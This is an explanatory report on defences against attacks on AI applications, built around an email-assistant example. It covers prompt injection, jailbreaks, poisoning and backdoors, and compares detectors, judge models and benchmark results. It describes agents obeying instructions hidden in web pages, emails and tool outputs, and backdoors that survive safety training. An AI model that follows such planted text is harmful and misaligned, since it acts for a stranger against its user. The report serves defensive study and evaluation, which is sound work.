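# Maturity of defences against attacks on generative AI applications

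## The attacks, the defences and what maturity means

A generative AI application is software that uses a large language model for part of its work. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and search engines that answer in sentences. These applications have the weaknesses of any software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, and others that come from the model. An AI-specific attack exploits the way a model learns from data or responds to text, rather than a flaw in the surrounding software.

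Prompt injection, the best-known of these attacks, got its name only in 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, lists the top ten risks for applications that use language models. In August 2026 prompt injection came first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* sets out the other nine, which include supply-chain risks and the poisoning of data and models.

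An email assistant might read an employee's mail and send messages in her name. A software company wrote the application, and another company, the model developer, trained the language model inside it. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and answer whatever needs an answer. The model does this by calling tools that fetch messages, look up contacts and send mail. A language model that carries out a task by calling tools is called an agent, and the text a tool returns is called tool output. Much of the tool output here is incoming mail, so anyone who knows the employee's address can write some of it.

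### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes any of this text, the application splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them in a single sequence. The sequence usually starts with the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), followed by the employee's request and then the messages that the tool fetched. The model uses the whole sequence, including the developer's instructions and any email from a stranger, to compute a probability for every possible next token, written P(next token | all tokens so far). The software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.

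Web applications have had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. Text that a visitor typed into a form could reach the database as a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The US standards institute NIST (2025) compares the two attacks because both use a channel meant for data to deliver instructions. David C accepts the comparison but thinks it is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never executes the text. A language model has no such separation to enforce, and he suspects that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely.

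### Where each attack enters

Some attacks come from the user. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. For example, the employee might word a request so that the assistant writes a persuasive phishing message, although the model developer trained the model to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's or the user's, and it is direct when the attacker is the user. If the application developer has told the assistant never to send mail outside the company, the employee would be using direct prompt injection if she typed something that got the model to ignore this rule.

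People in the field disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) treats it as one, while the programmer Simon Willison (2024) insists that the two are different and complains that people confuse the terms. The disagreement matters because a vendor who follows OWASP's usage can quote a detection rate for "prompt injection" from a test that consists mostly of jailbreaks, and a buyer can learn little from that figure about how well the product detects hostile email.

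Hostile email is the most important case for the assistant. Somebody outside the company sends the employee a message that contains instructions for the model. When she asks for her summary, the tool fetches that message with the rest, and the model may act on it, for instance by forwarding other messages to the sender. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material that the model reads for a user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that they could steer Bing's chat assistant with web page text that human visitors could not see. They also described email assistants as a target. An assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass the injected text to the user's contacts, whose assistants would pass it on again, so the text would spread like a computer worm.

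The indirect form is hard to defend against because the attacker needs so little. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only the ability to put content somewhere the agent will look, such as an email, a web page, a document or a database record. NIST adds that the user is often the victim of these attacks, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A company therefore cannot deal with the problem by vetting its users.

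Other attacks happen before the assistant is in use. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Model developers collect text from a huge number of websites that they do not control, so an attacker who controls one of those sites can plant material there. Attackers may have a more direct route if the application developer trains the model further ("fine-tuning") on the company's old correspondence, because everybody who ever wrote to the company has then contributed to the training data. NIST describes a partial precedent, in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let their mail through. That filter was a much simpler model, and because it learned continuously from new mail, it was easier to poison than a language model whose training ended months ago.

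A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The assistant might handle mail correctly for a year, then stop refusing any request when a message contains a certain phrase. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning training data, or a supplier can build one into a model and give the model away. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a developer who adapts someone else's model cannot assume that this removes any backdoor.

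Attacks can also come through components that the application developer gets from others. The developer may download the model as a file from a public repository, and may install an add-on that somebody else wrote, such as one that connects the assistant to a calendar. A malicious file or add-on can carry ordinary hostile code, a problem that predates generative AI. A model file can also carry a backdoor in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. This is harder to deal with because reviewers cannot find problems in weights by reading them, as they can with source code.

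### Where the defences sit

Defences are at least as varied as the attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) collects 41 papers that propose or study defences against prompt injection alone and sorts them into three levels. For the email assistant, it is easier to group defences by when they act.

Before the assistant goes into service, its developer can check what went into it. If the publisher of a training dataset releases a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the data), the developer can confirm that the download matches it. A match shows that nobody altered the data on the way, though the data may not have been clean to begin with. The developer can also scan model files and add-ons for hostile code, and attack the finished assistant, by hand or with software, to find its weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. NIST cautions that such exercises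 measure a model at one moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find.

Once the assistant is running, a detector can screen text from the inbox before it reaches the model. A detector is a classifier or model that labels text as an attack or as harmless. It is often part of a guardrail, a product or component outside the main model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Some detectors look for known phrases, but David C warns against this because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Detectors that are themselves language models cope better with rewording, but NIST notes that they can also be attacked, and that their failures may correlate with those of the model they protect, so wording that deceives the assistant could also deceive the detector.

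The model developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests and to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. The application developer can mark incoming mail as data. Both measures make the model less likely to obey a stranger's email, but neither truly separates instructions from data in the token sequence.

Limits on what the agent may do, by contrast, are meant to hold even after an attack on the model has succeeded. David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to send mail in the employee's name, so the assistant has none either while it is reading a stranger's message. Ordinary program code enforces the limit, so the wording of the email cannot change it. The limit also stops the assistant from answering the stranger's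 message, which makes it much less useful for handling mail. The developer might let the assistant draft a reply and have the employee press "send", but this works only as long as she reads the drafts.

NIST, David C and OWASP's 2026 list all recommend designing the application on the assumption that an injection will eventually succeed. So much agreement among advisers is striking, but it is not a measurement.

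The last defences are monitoring and repair. The company can log what the model read, what it wrote and which tools it called, and look for odd patterns. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls in particular, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. If the company finds an attack, it can block the sender, withdraw a permission or update the detector, but it cannot recall an email already sent to an outsider.

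### Three rates

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 200 attack emails and 10,000 harmless ones. The detector flags 180 of the attacks and 50 of the harmless ones. The model acts on 12 of the 20 attacks that get past the detector.

- The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 180 ÷ 200 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags: 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5%.
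- The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is reached: 12 ÷ 200 = 6%.

A detection rate is informative only alongside the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags every message catches 100% of attacks. Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a company receives 100,000 emails a day and ten are attacks, a detector with the rates above flags nine attacks and about 500 harmless messages. Only about one alert in 57 is then a real attack, and many reviewers would stop looking carefully within a week.

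The attack success rate measures the whole application, including its detector, model and permissions, so it is closer to what the company cares about. But testers have to decide what counts as the attacker's goal, because a model that writes a suspicious sentence has done less harm than one that sends a confidential file. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide, advises testers to look for harmful actions where they would take effect and to rely less on scanning the model's output. It also advises them to repeat each test, because the same model can respond differently to the same input, and to report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

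The number of attempts also matters, and a 6% success rate per attempt is far from safe if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends twenty emails has a 1 − 0.94²⁰ = 71% chance that at least one works. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not quite independent. They all face the same defence, and the attacker learns along the way.

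### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The detection rate and the attack success rate both depend on which attacks the tester chose. The easy option is a static attack set, a fixed collection of known attacks that a tester can run against any number of products and rerun after every update. OWASP AI Exchange describes how to build a decent test from such a set. Testers collect known attacks and tailor them to the application, so that an attack on the email assistant tries to make it send mail. They deliver the attacks by the same route as real mail, with the production filters switched on, and add automatic variations such as synonyms or changed formatting.

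In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses feedback from earlier attempts to adjust the attack to the particular defence it faces. He sends the assistant a message, sees whether it did what he wanted, changes the message and tries again. If he can buy the same assistant, he can do this privately, and the victim's company sees only the final version. This makes the advice to watch for failed attempts less useful.

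The two kinds of test can produce very different results for the same detector. A static set measures how well it recognises already documented attacks, and the detector's developers may have trained it on those attacks or similar ones. NIST says a defence must also withstand unforeseen attacks, so researchers who propose one should try to break it themselves. It concedes that this is slow and difficult. Researchers often do it badly for that reason, and defences that look very powerful when published soon turn out not to be robust.

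### Five questions about maturity

In security, "maturity" usually describes an organisation. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026) presents a scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with twelve categories and five levels. Mogull says it grades a company's security programme and does not measure any single AI project. OWASP released its own scheme in June 2026, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes. It combines four levels of governance with six types of AI adoption, from tools that staff use without permission to agents that a company builds itself, and includes a warning for companies whose governance lags behind what they have deployed. Both schemes are useful to managers, but a company could fit OWASP's description of its top level, with live dashboards and a switch to stop every agent, and still rely on a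 detector that misses half of all attacks.

Judging the defences themselves takes other questions. The five below are a working yardstick and not a published standard.

1. Does the defence catch known attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate? What is tolerable depends on the consequence: holding a harmless email for review costs a minute, and deleting it may cost a customer. Permission limits flag nothing, so for them "catch" means that the attack fails.
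2. Does it catch new ones? These are attacks that the makers of the defence had not seen when they built it.
3. Does it hold against an attacker who adapts? One who knows the defence is there and has many tries is the relevant opponent wherever the assistant can reach something worth stealing.
4. Has someone without a stake tested it? Makers who try to break their own product do what NIST asks of them, but they still choose the attacks and decide what to publish.
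5. Does it work in daily operation, with real mail, hurried staff and software that changes every few weeks?

Daily operation is the hardest of these to get evidence on. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make its top ten if recorded incidents alone decided the ranking. It says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if victims never noticed the attacks, or if criminals still found stolen passwords easier to use. A company cannot tell from the count alone which explanation applies.

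## How detectors decide what is an attack

In the email assistant, a detector sits between the tool that fetches mail and the language model. It computes a score for each message, and ordinary software compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the message enters the token sequence. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score, but the steps before and after scoring also cause errors.

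### From message to verdict

A detector accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, its context length. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the tool output of simulated agents. The detectors' context lengths ranged from 512 tokens, about 400 words of English, to 2,048. Most of these detectors ignore any text beyond the limit, so the assistant may read an instruction near the end of a long email that the detector never checked. A few split long text into windows, score each window and keep the highest score. This covers the whole text, but each window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each window has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and the windows err independently, a harmless thread that fills twenty windows has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of being flagged.

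The detector then splits the text into tokens from its own vocabulary. Odd spacing inside a word can break it into fragments that were rare in the detector's training data. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to the tokenisation of Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 that counters this trick.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple detector scores prompts for harm. A small language model turns the prompt into a list of 384 numbers, x, that represents its meaning. The simplest version of the detector uses a list of weights, w, one for each number, and a constant, b, all learned in training. The score is p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w·x + b, so a large positive z gives a score near 1 and a large negative z gives a score near 0. The software blocks the prompt if p is at or above a threshold.

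A message below the threshold passes. If a message is above it, the application can drop the message or stop the task and ask a person. Liu counts both as a lost task when the message was harmless. The employee experiences them differently, because a dropped message is missing from her summary and she may never find out.

### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail. Suppose a missed attack costs the company M and a false alarm costs F. If the score p were the true probability that a message is an attack, flagging the message would cost less on average than letting it through whenever p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, so the threshold would be F ÷ (F + M). A company that considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a false alarm would set it at 0.01.

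Scores are not true probabilities, though, partly because attacks are far more common in training data than in real mail. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained a detector, later renamed PIGuard, on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks. About one training text in five was an attack, compared with ten messages in 100,000 in the company inbox imagined earlier. If a score of 0.5 were exactly right for the training mix, a message with that score in the inbox would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of being an attack.

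A company therefore has to run the detector on its own harmless mail and see how much of it gets flagged. Lowering that share can mean missing many more attacks. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 73% of the injected tool outputs in one of Liu's tests and 20% of the harmless ones. At a threshold that cut false alarms to 1%, it caught 2% of the attacks. Even this comparison favours the detector, because Liu picked the threshold using the same harmless texts on which the test measured it, while a company has to pick one before its mail arrives.

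### Small classifiers

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) finds that open-source detectors rely mostly on hand-written patterns and fine-tuned classifiers. Attackers can evade the patterns by rewording an attack. A classifier learns from labelled examples of harmless and malicious text, so it can recognise an attack even when the wording matches no pattern.

Meta's first Prompt Guard was of this kind. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a model with 86 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that looks for both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard also build on DeBERTa, a family of compact models that classify text rather than generate it. All of these detectors normally receive only the suspicious text.

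What detectors can do depends largely on their training data. Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets and found few attacks in some formats, such as spreadsheet files, so they had a larger model write 435 more attacks in 17 formats, including email. Additions like these help with gaps that the developers know about. Before a further correction, the enlarged training set made the detector better at catching attacks but also worsened its tendency to flag harmless text that contained suspicious words.

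### Over-defence

Li and Liu use the term "over-defence" for flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. Attack texts often contain words such as "ignore", and a classifier can learn to rely on the word without learning what an attack is. In their example, a programmer asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code. ProtectAI's second detector wrongly labelled the question an injection, and its attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each word, were concentrated on "ignore". Attention weights are only suggestive evidence of what caused a verdict.

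To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attack texts than in harmless ones, then removed irrelevant words with the help of a language model and three human reviewers. They had the model write 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words. The first Prompt Guard let through fewer than 1% of these texts, and ProtectAI's second detector let through 57%.

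Every text in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Li and Liu therefore make a poor comparison when they describe 57% as close to random guessing. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that screens for harmful content, let through 99.7% of NotInject but caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

To remove the shortcuts a trained detector has learned, the researchers first feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token that the detector flags reveals a shortcut. They then generate 1,000 harmless texts from the flagged tokens, add them to the training data and retrain the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject texts that the detector let through rose from 64% to 87%, and detection of attacks improved by about one percentage point. An older technique for removing shortcuts achieved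 nearly the same gain on NotInject but reduced detection by ten percentage points.

Newer models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found false-positive rates between zero and 10.6% among several guard models, the highest being for IBM's Granite on texts with three trigger words. Some of the improvement may have little to do with over-defence, since several of these models screen mainly for harmful content and so are less likely to react to the word "ignore". False positives can also increase again when a developer adds another detector. Munirathinam added one that aligns incoming text with known attack phrases, a technique from bioinformatics, and the false-positive rate on NotInject rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

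NotInject also covers only suspicious words. PIGuard, whose developers trained it specifically against over-defence, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's confirmation that a password had been updated, although the message contained no instruction. Liu traced many such errors to format. Removing the field names from structured tool output and leaving only the values cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20% to 6.7% and barely changed detection. A developer who has tested a detector only on ordinary prose may therefore underestimate how often it will flag harmless database records.

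### What the text alone cannot settle

Better training cannot remove every error, because the text alone may not show whether a request is an attack. For example, if an employee asks her assistant to send the March figures to the auditor, the assistant should do it. If her finance director emails the same request, she probably wants it done. If a stranger emails it and supplies the auditor's address, it may well be an attack. The wording can be identical in all three cases, and a detector that receives only the text must then give them the same score. Every threshold therefore either lets the attack through or flags the legitimate requests.

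The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard was meant to catch any attempt to redirect the model, but it produced too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to what they call explicit jailbreaking techniques, meaning wording openly intended to override the model's instructions. The narrower scope made it more precise but left politely worded attacks to other defences.

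An attack can look like an ordinary request. In one test case, a user asked an agent to order Halloween goods. The product search returned only an added sentence, which asked the agent to start over and list the apartments saved in a rental app. The agent concluded that the user had changed her mind and listed them. This would have been correct if she had typed the sentence herself.

A detector therefore needs information about who wrote the text and what the user asked for. The application can supply part of this because it can identify which tool returned the text, but a forged address or a hijacked account can still misrepresent the sender. Extra information helps only if the detector has been trained to use it. Sheltron, a small detector from 2026, accepts a label for the source of a text, and the correct label cut its false-positive rate on simulated customer-service records from 86%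 to 4.4%. When Liu also gave it the user's request, an input its documentation does not cover, the rate rose to 70%.

### Judges that know the request

A general language model can use such information without special training. In Liu's version, a model with seven or eight billion parameters reads the user's request and one tool output, then judges whether anything in the output is meant to push the assistant into work the user didn't request. The score is P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)), where P is the probability that the model assigns to each word as the first word of its answer.

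AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, applies the same idea to the agent's behaviour. After each step, the judge receives the user's goal, a record of the steps so far and the agent's latest action with its stated reasoning. It decides whether the action serves the goal. In one example, a user wants feedback sent to two people about their websites. The judge accepts a visit to the first site but flags the action when the agent opens an unrelated third site.

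A judge of this kind can catch a politely worded attack because the resulting action looks out of place. However, an injection can also manipulate the judge itself. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by withholding tool output from the judge. The agent's reasoning may still repeat the attacker's text, so Chennabasappa and colleagues also scan the judge's input with Prompt Guard.

Small judges tend to flag too much legitimate work. On the Halloween order, a model with one billion parameters correctly flagged the detour to the rental app, but the reason it gave was the search for products, which the user wanted. A test that counts only verdicts would mark this as a success. The larger judges explained the problem correctly, and in Meta's tests they blocked far less legitimate work.

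Detection also depends on the question in the judge's prompt. Liu's judges looked for unrequested actions, and one of them caught just 1% of the injections that only changed how the assistant answered the user's question. Liu tried only one prompt, and a broader question might have caught more of these, probably with more false alarms.

### Tests that an injection should disturb

Some checks test suspicious text on a model and look for signs that the model followed instructions in it, rather than asking a model to classify the text.

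In known-answer detection, the software generates a random key and tells a separate model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then appends the incoming email. If the key is missing from the output, the model has presumably followed something in the email instead, and the software flags the message. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by making the separate model easier to hijack, which makes the detector more sensitive.

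Their training alternates between two steps. The first searches for attack text that misleads the main model but leaves the key intact. The second adjusts the detection model so that only contaminated text destroys the key. It does this by minimising β × L(clean) − L(contaminated), where L measures how far the output is from the key and β sets the weight of false alarms relative to missed attacks. Liu and colleagues report almost no false alarms and at most 7% missed attacks, but *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that the basic design has a flaw that further fine-tuning cannot easily fix.

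DataSentinel does not see the user's request, and it is weaker when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. If the user wants a message checked for spam, the attacker may only need wording that changes the answer to "not spam", with no separate task to stop the detector from repeating its key. The detector also works poorly against users who try to extract an application's system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that it flagged 38.3% of such queries, which often just ask for the prompt and contain nothing that looks like a hijacking.

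Before the agent acts, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the step a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the call probably came from the tool output and not from the user. *MELON* compares descriptions of the calls and raises an alarm if their similarity is above 0.8. For emails it compares only the recipients, since two runs rarely word a message identically. It also keeps every call from the runs with the neutral request, because the agent may do the user's task first and the attacker's several steps later.

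One advantage is that a failed injection does not interrupt the user's task. If the agent ignores the attacker and carries on with the task, the calls differ, so the detector does not stop it. A detector that screens text would have stopped the task.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, MELON raised nine false alarms on 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not errors. That is generous to MELON, because an employee who asks her assistant to answer whatever messages need an answer is also telling it to act on other people's requests, and she would see an alarm on every such message as a fault.

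MELON compares only tool calls, so it misses attacks that work through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed, and 73% were of this type.

### Filters on the output

A filter on the main model's output can address some of these cases, because it examines the result rather than the wording of the attack. Meta's Llama Guard models, for instance, check answers as well as prompts for categories of harmful content. Code Shield, another part of LlamaFirewall, looks for insecure patterns in code a model has written.

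Code Shield can help even when nobody is attacking. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a coding agent that copies a database query from a popular web post. The post isn't malicious, but its code is vulnerable to SQL injection. There is no attack for a detector to find, but Code Shield rejects the code and the agent tries again. Code Shield found 79% of the insecure code in hand-labelled samples.

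Output filters are limited because somebody must specify what bad output looks like. This is feasible for known programming errors, passwords and card numbers. It is much harder for the email assistant, where an ordinary paragraph may be confidential and the only thing wrong with the message is its recipient.

### Time and cost

The published delays span more than two orders of magnitude.

| Check | Added time | Source |
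|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, under its earlier name | 15 ms | Li and Liu |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 19 ms per 512 tokens | Chennabasappa and colleagues |
| Reflex-Guard | 38 ms | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 92 ms per 512 tokens | Chennabasappa and colleagues |
| Llama Guard family | 255–400 ms | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 710 ms | Li and Liu |
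| AlignmentCheck | 860 and 1,490 ms for two steps | Chennabasappa and colleagues |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 7,907 ms | Li and Liu |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The first Prompt Guard took 15 ms in Li and Liu's measurements and 92 ms in Meta's, so test conditions alone can make a sixfold difference. The GPT-4o figure dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. Still, the gap between small classifiers and large judges is too wide for test conditions to explain.

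Delays add up because an agent may need a check at every step. Over ten short tool outputs, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 adds about a fifth of a second, while a judge that takes one second per step adds ten seconds. MELON can run its second pass alongside the first to limit the delay, but this roughly doubles the cost of model calls. DataSentinel runs each text it checks through a model with seven billion parameters.

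Guardrail toolkits favour small classifiers largely because they run on cheap hardware and, as Liu points out, require no change to the agent or its model. Ahmed and colleagues add that a local detector protects privacy by keeping prompts inside the company, which matters to hospitals, banks and law firms that may not be allowed to send them to an outside service. Their target of under 100 ms per request is less persuasive as a general rule. It makes sense for live conversation, but an assistant that processes email in the background could easily take another second to check a suspicious message.

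Developers can also combine fast and slow checks. Code Shield begins with a scan that takes about 60 ms and sends only suspicious code to a second scan that takes about 300 ms. In Meta's own use, the first scan is enough in roughly 90% of cases. This arrangement is riskier for prompt injection. A judge that examines only what a small classifier has flagged can correct false alarms but cannot catch attacks the classifier missed. Chennabasappa and colleagues are exploring checks triggered by risk instead. For the email assistant, this could mean calling the judge whenever the assistant is about to send something, whatever score the incoming mail received.

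## Detection and false-alarm rates on known attacks

A company can choose from more than a dozen freely available detectors to screen its assistant's incoming mail, most obviously by comparing their scores on public benchmarks. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), Mozilla.ai compared ten of them on attacks from BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and other documents with hidden instructions. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Sentinel had a slightly better overall score on emails, although it caught fewer of the attacks (82%), and it caught only 2% of those in tables. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard protected well against indirect prompt injection while still letting harmless prompts through.

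The published figures cast doubt on the last part. The comparison gave each detector's precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) but not its false-positive rate. PIGuard's precision on the email test was 79%. The test contained 11,250 attacks and 11,248 harmless texts, so PIGuard must have flagged roughly 2,900 of the harmless ones, or 26%. The figures for tables give almost the same rate.

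F1, the main score in the comparison, hides this. It combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). The test in the table had twice as many attacks as harmless texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a precision of 67%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.80. One of the ten detectors tested had the same F1. Published results also often leave out false-positive rates. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own product, collected the results published for competitors and found that the false-positive rate was the figure most often missing.

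Every email and table in the test contained an attack, while the harmless texts were prompts from a different dataset, WildGuardMix. A detector could therefore also have scored well just by telling emails and tables from prompts.

### Replaying an agent's harmless work

Liu asked whether benchmark scores like these predict how a detector performs inside an agent. To find out, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, and got them from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and chat tools. AgentDojo includes, for every user task, the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu's software made those calls without a language model and saved the outputs. The simulated data contained no planted attacks, so all 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, were harmless and every flag was a false alarm.

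To get attacked outputs, Liu placed one of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks wherever the simulation lets an outsider write text, such as the description of a calendar event, and made the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run and harmless if it did not. An earlier attempt had searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo reformats long passages, so the search missed every output that carried one of the attacks and labelled it harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

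Liu repeated the test on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added 62 from the InjecAgent benchmark to product names, which a marketplace seller might write. The third test used BIPIA with its own clean emails, tables and code as the harmless texts, which removes the shortcut in Mozilla.ai's version.

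The table gives Liu's results, in per cent, for all fifteen detectors and the two general language models that acted as judges. The "tasks stopped" columns show how often a detector at its default threshold flagged at least one output in a task with no attack. The "caught" columns show detection rates at a threshold that limits false positives to 1% on that test.

| Detector | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
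|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 1.6 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 17.5 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 3.1 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | 9.0 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | 9.6 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
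| TestSavant | 10.3 | 3.4 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 97.9 | 99.6 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 28.9 | 6.7 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 53.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 34.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 59.8 | 20.9 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1 | 80.3 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

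### Which results carry over

ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. It flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs, although the flagged outputs contained no instructions. A company that tested the detector on ordinary prose would not have seen this problem, because it flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages.

Detectors with higher false-positive rates on one agent benchmark tended to have higher rates on the other. Liu ranked the detectors by false-positive rate on each benchmark and found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.67 between the two orders, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. For detection rates, the correlation was only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. None of the detection-rate correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with only fifteen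 detectors, a moderate link between the two agent benchmarks remains possible.

PIGuard, the winner of Mozilla.ai's comparison, came first on BIPIA with 95.1% and thirteenth of the fifteen on AgentDojo with 2.1%. Its BIPIA result therefore holds even with fairer harmless texts, but Liu shows that this result does not support the claim that PIGuard protects agents. Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks, with 82.2% and 100%, but caught 37.7% on BIPIA. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped ranks between the two agent benchmarks, although both benchmarks involve structured records from simulated tools.

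PIGuard's 2.1% is low because the detector gives some harmless outputs, such as the password confirmation described earlier, the maximum score. A threshold that lets nearly all harmless outputs through must therefore be so high that almost no attack reaches it. On AgentDojo, a randomly chosen injected output still scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time.

PIGuard caught 73% of injected outputs at its default threshold, but it also flagged about 42% of the same outputs before they contained an attack (calculated by subtraction from Liu's other figures).

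The AgentDojo percentages are less precise than they look. The test's 585 harmless outputs are 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template. One per cent of 195 is about two, so one or two unusual outputs can determine the threshold. For the Llama judge, Liu gives 55.3% with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%, and even that may be too narrow if the calculation treated the copies as separate outputs. PIGuard's interval runs from 0% to 4.4%, so chance does not explain its sharp drop. Five other AgentDojo templates produced a similar ranking.

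Detection rates vary widely by type of attack. AgentDojo's attacks all try to make the agent take some action, and their wording openly addresses the model. BIPIA also includes injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and every other approach that Liu broke down by attack type caught 20% or less. Even when the task is harmless, a successful injection means that a stranger's text has taken control of the agent, and a later attacker may ask for something harmful.

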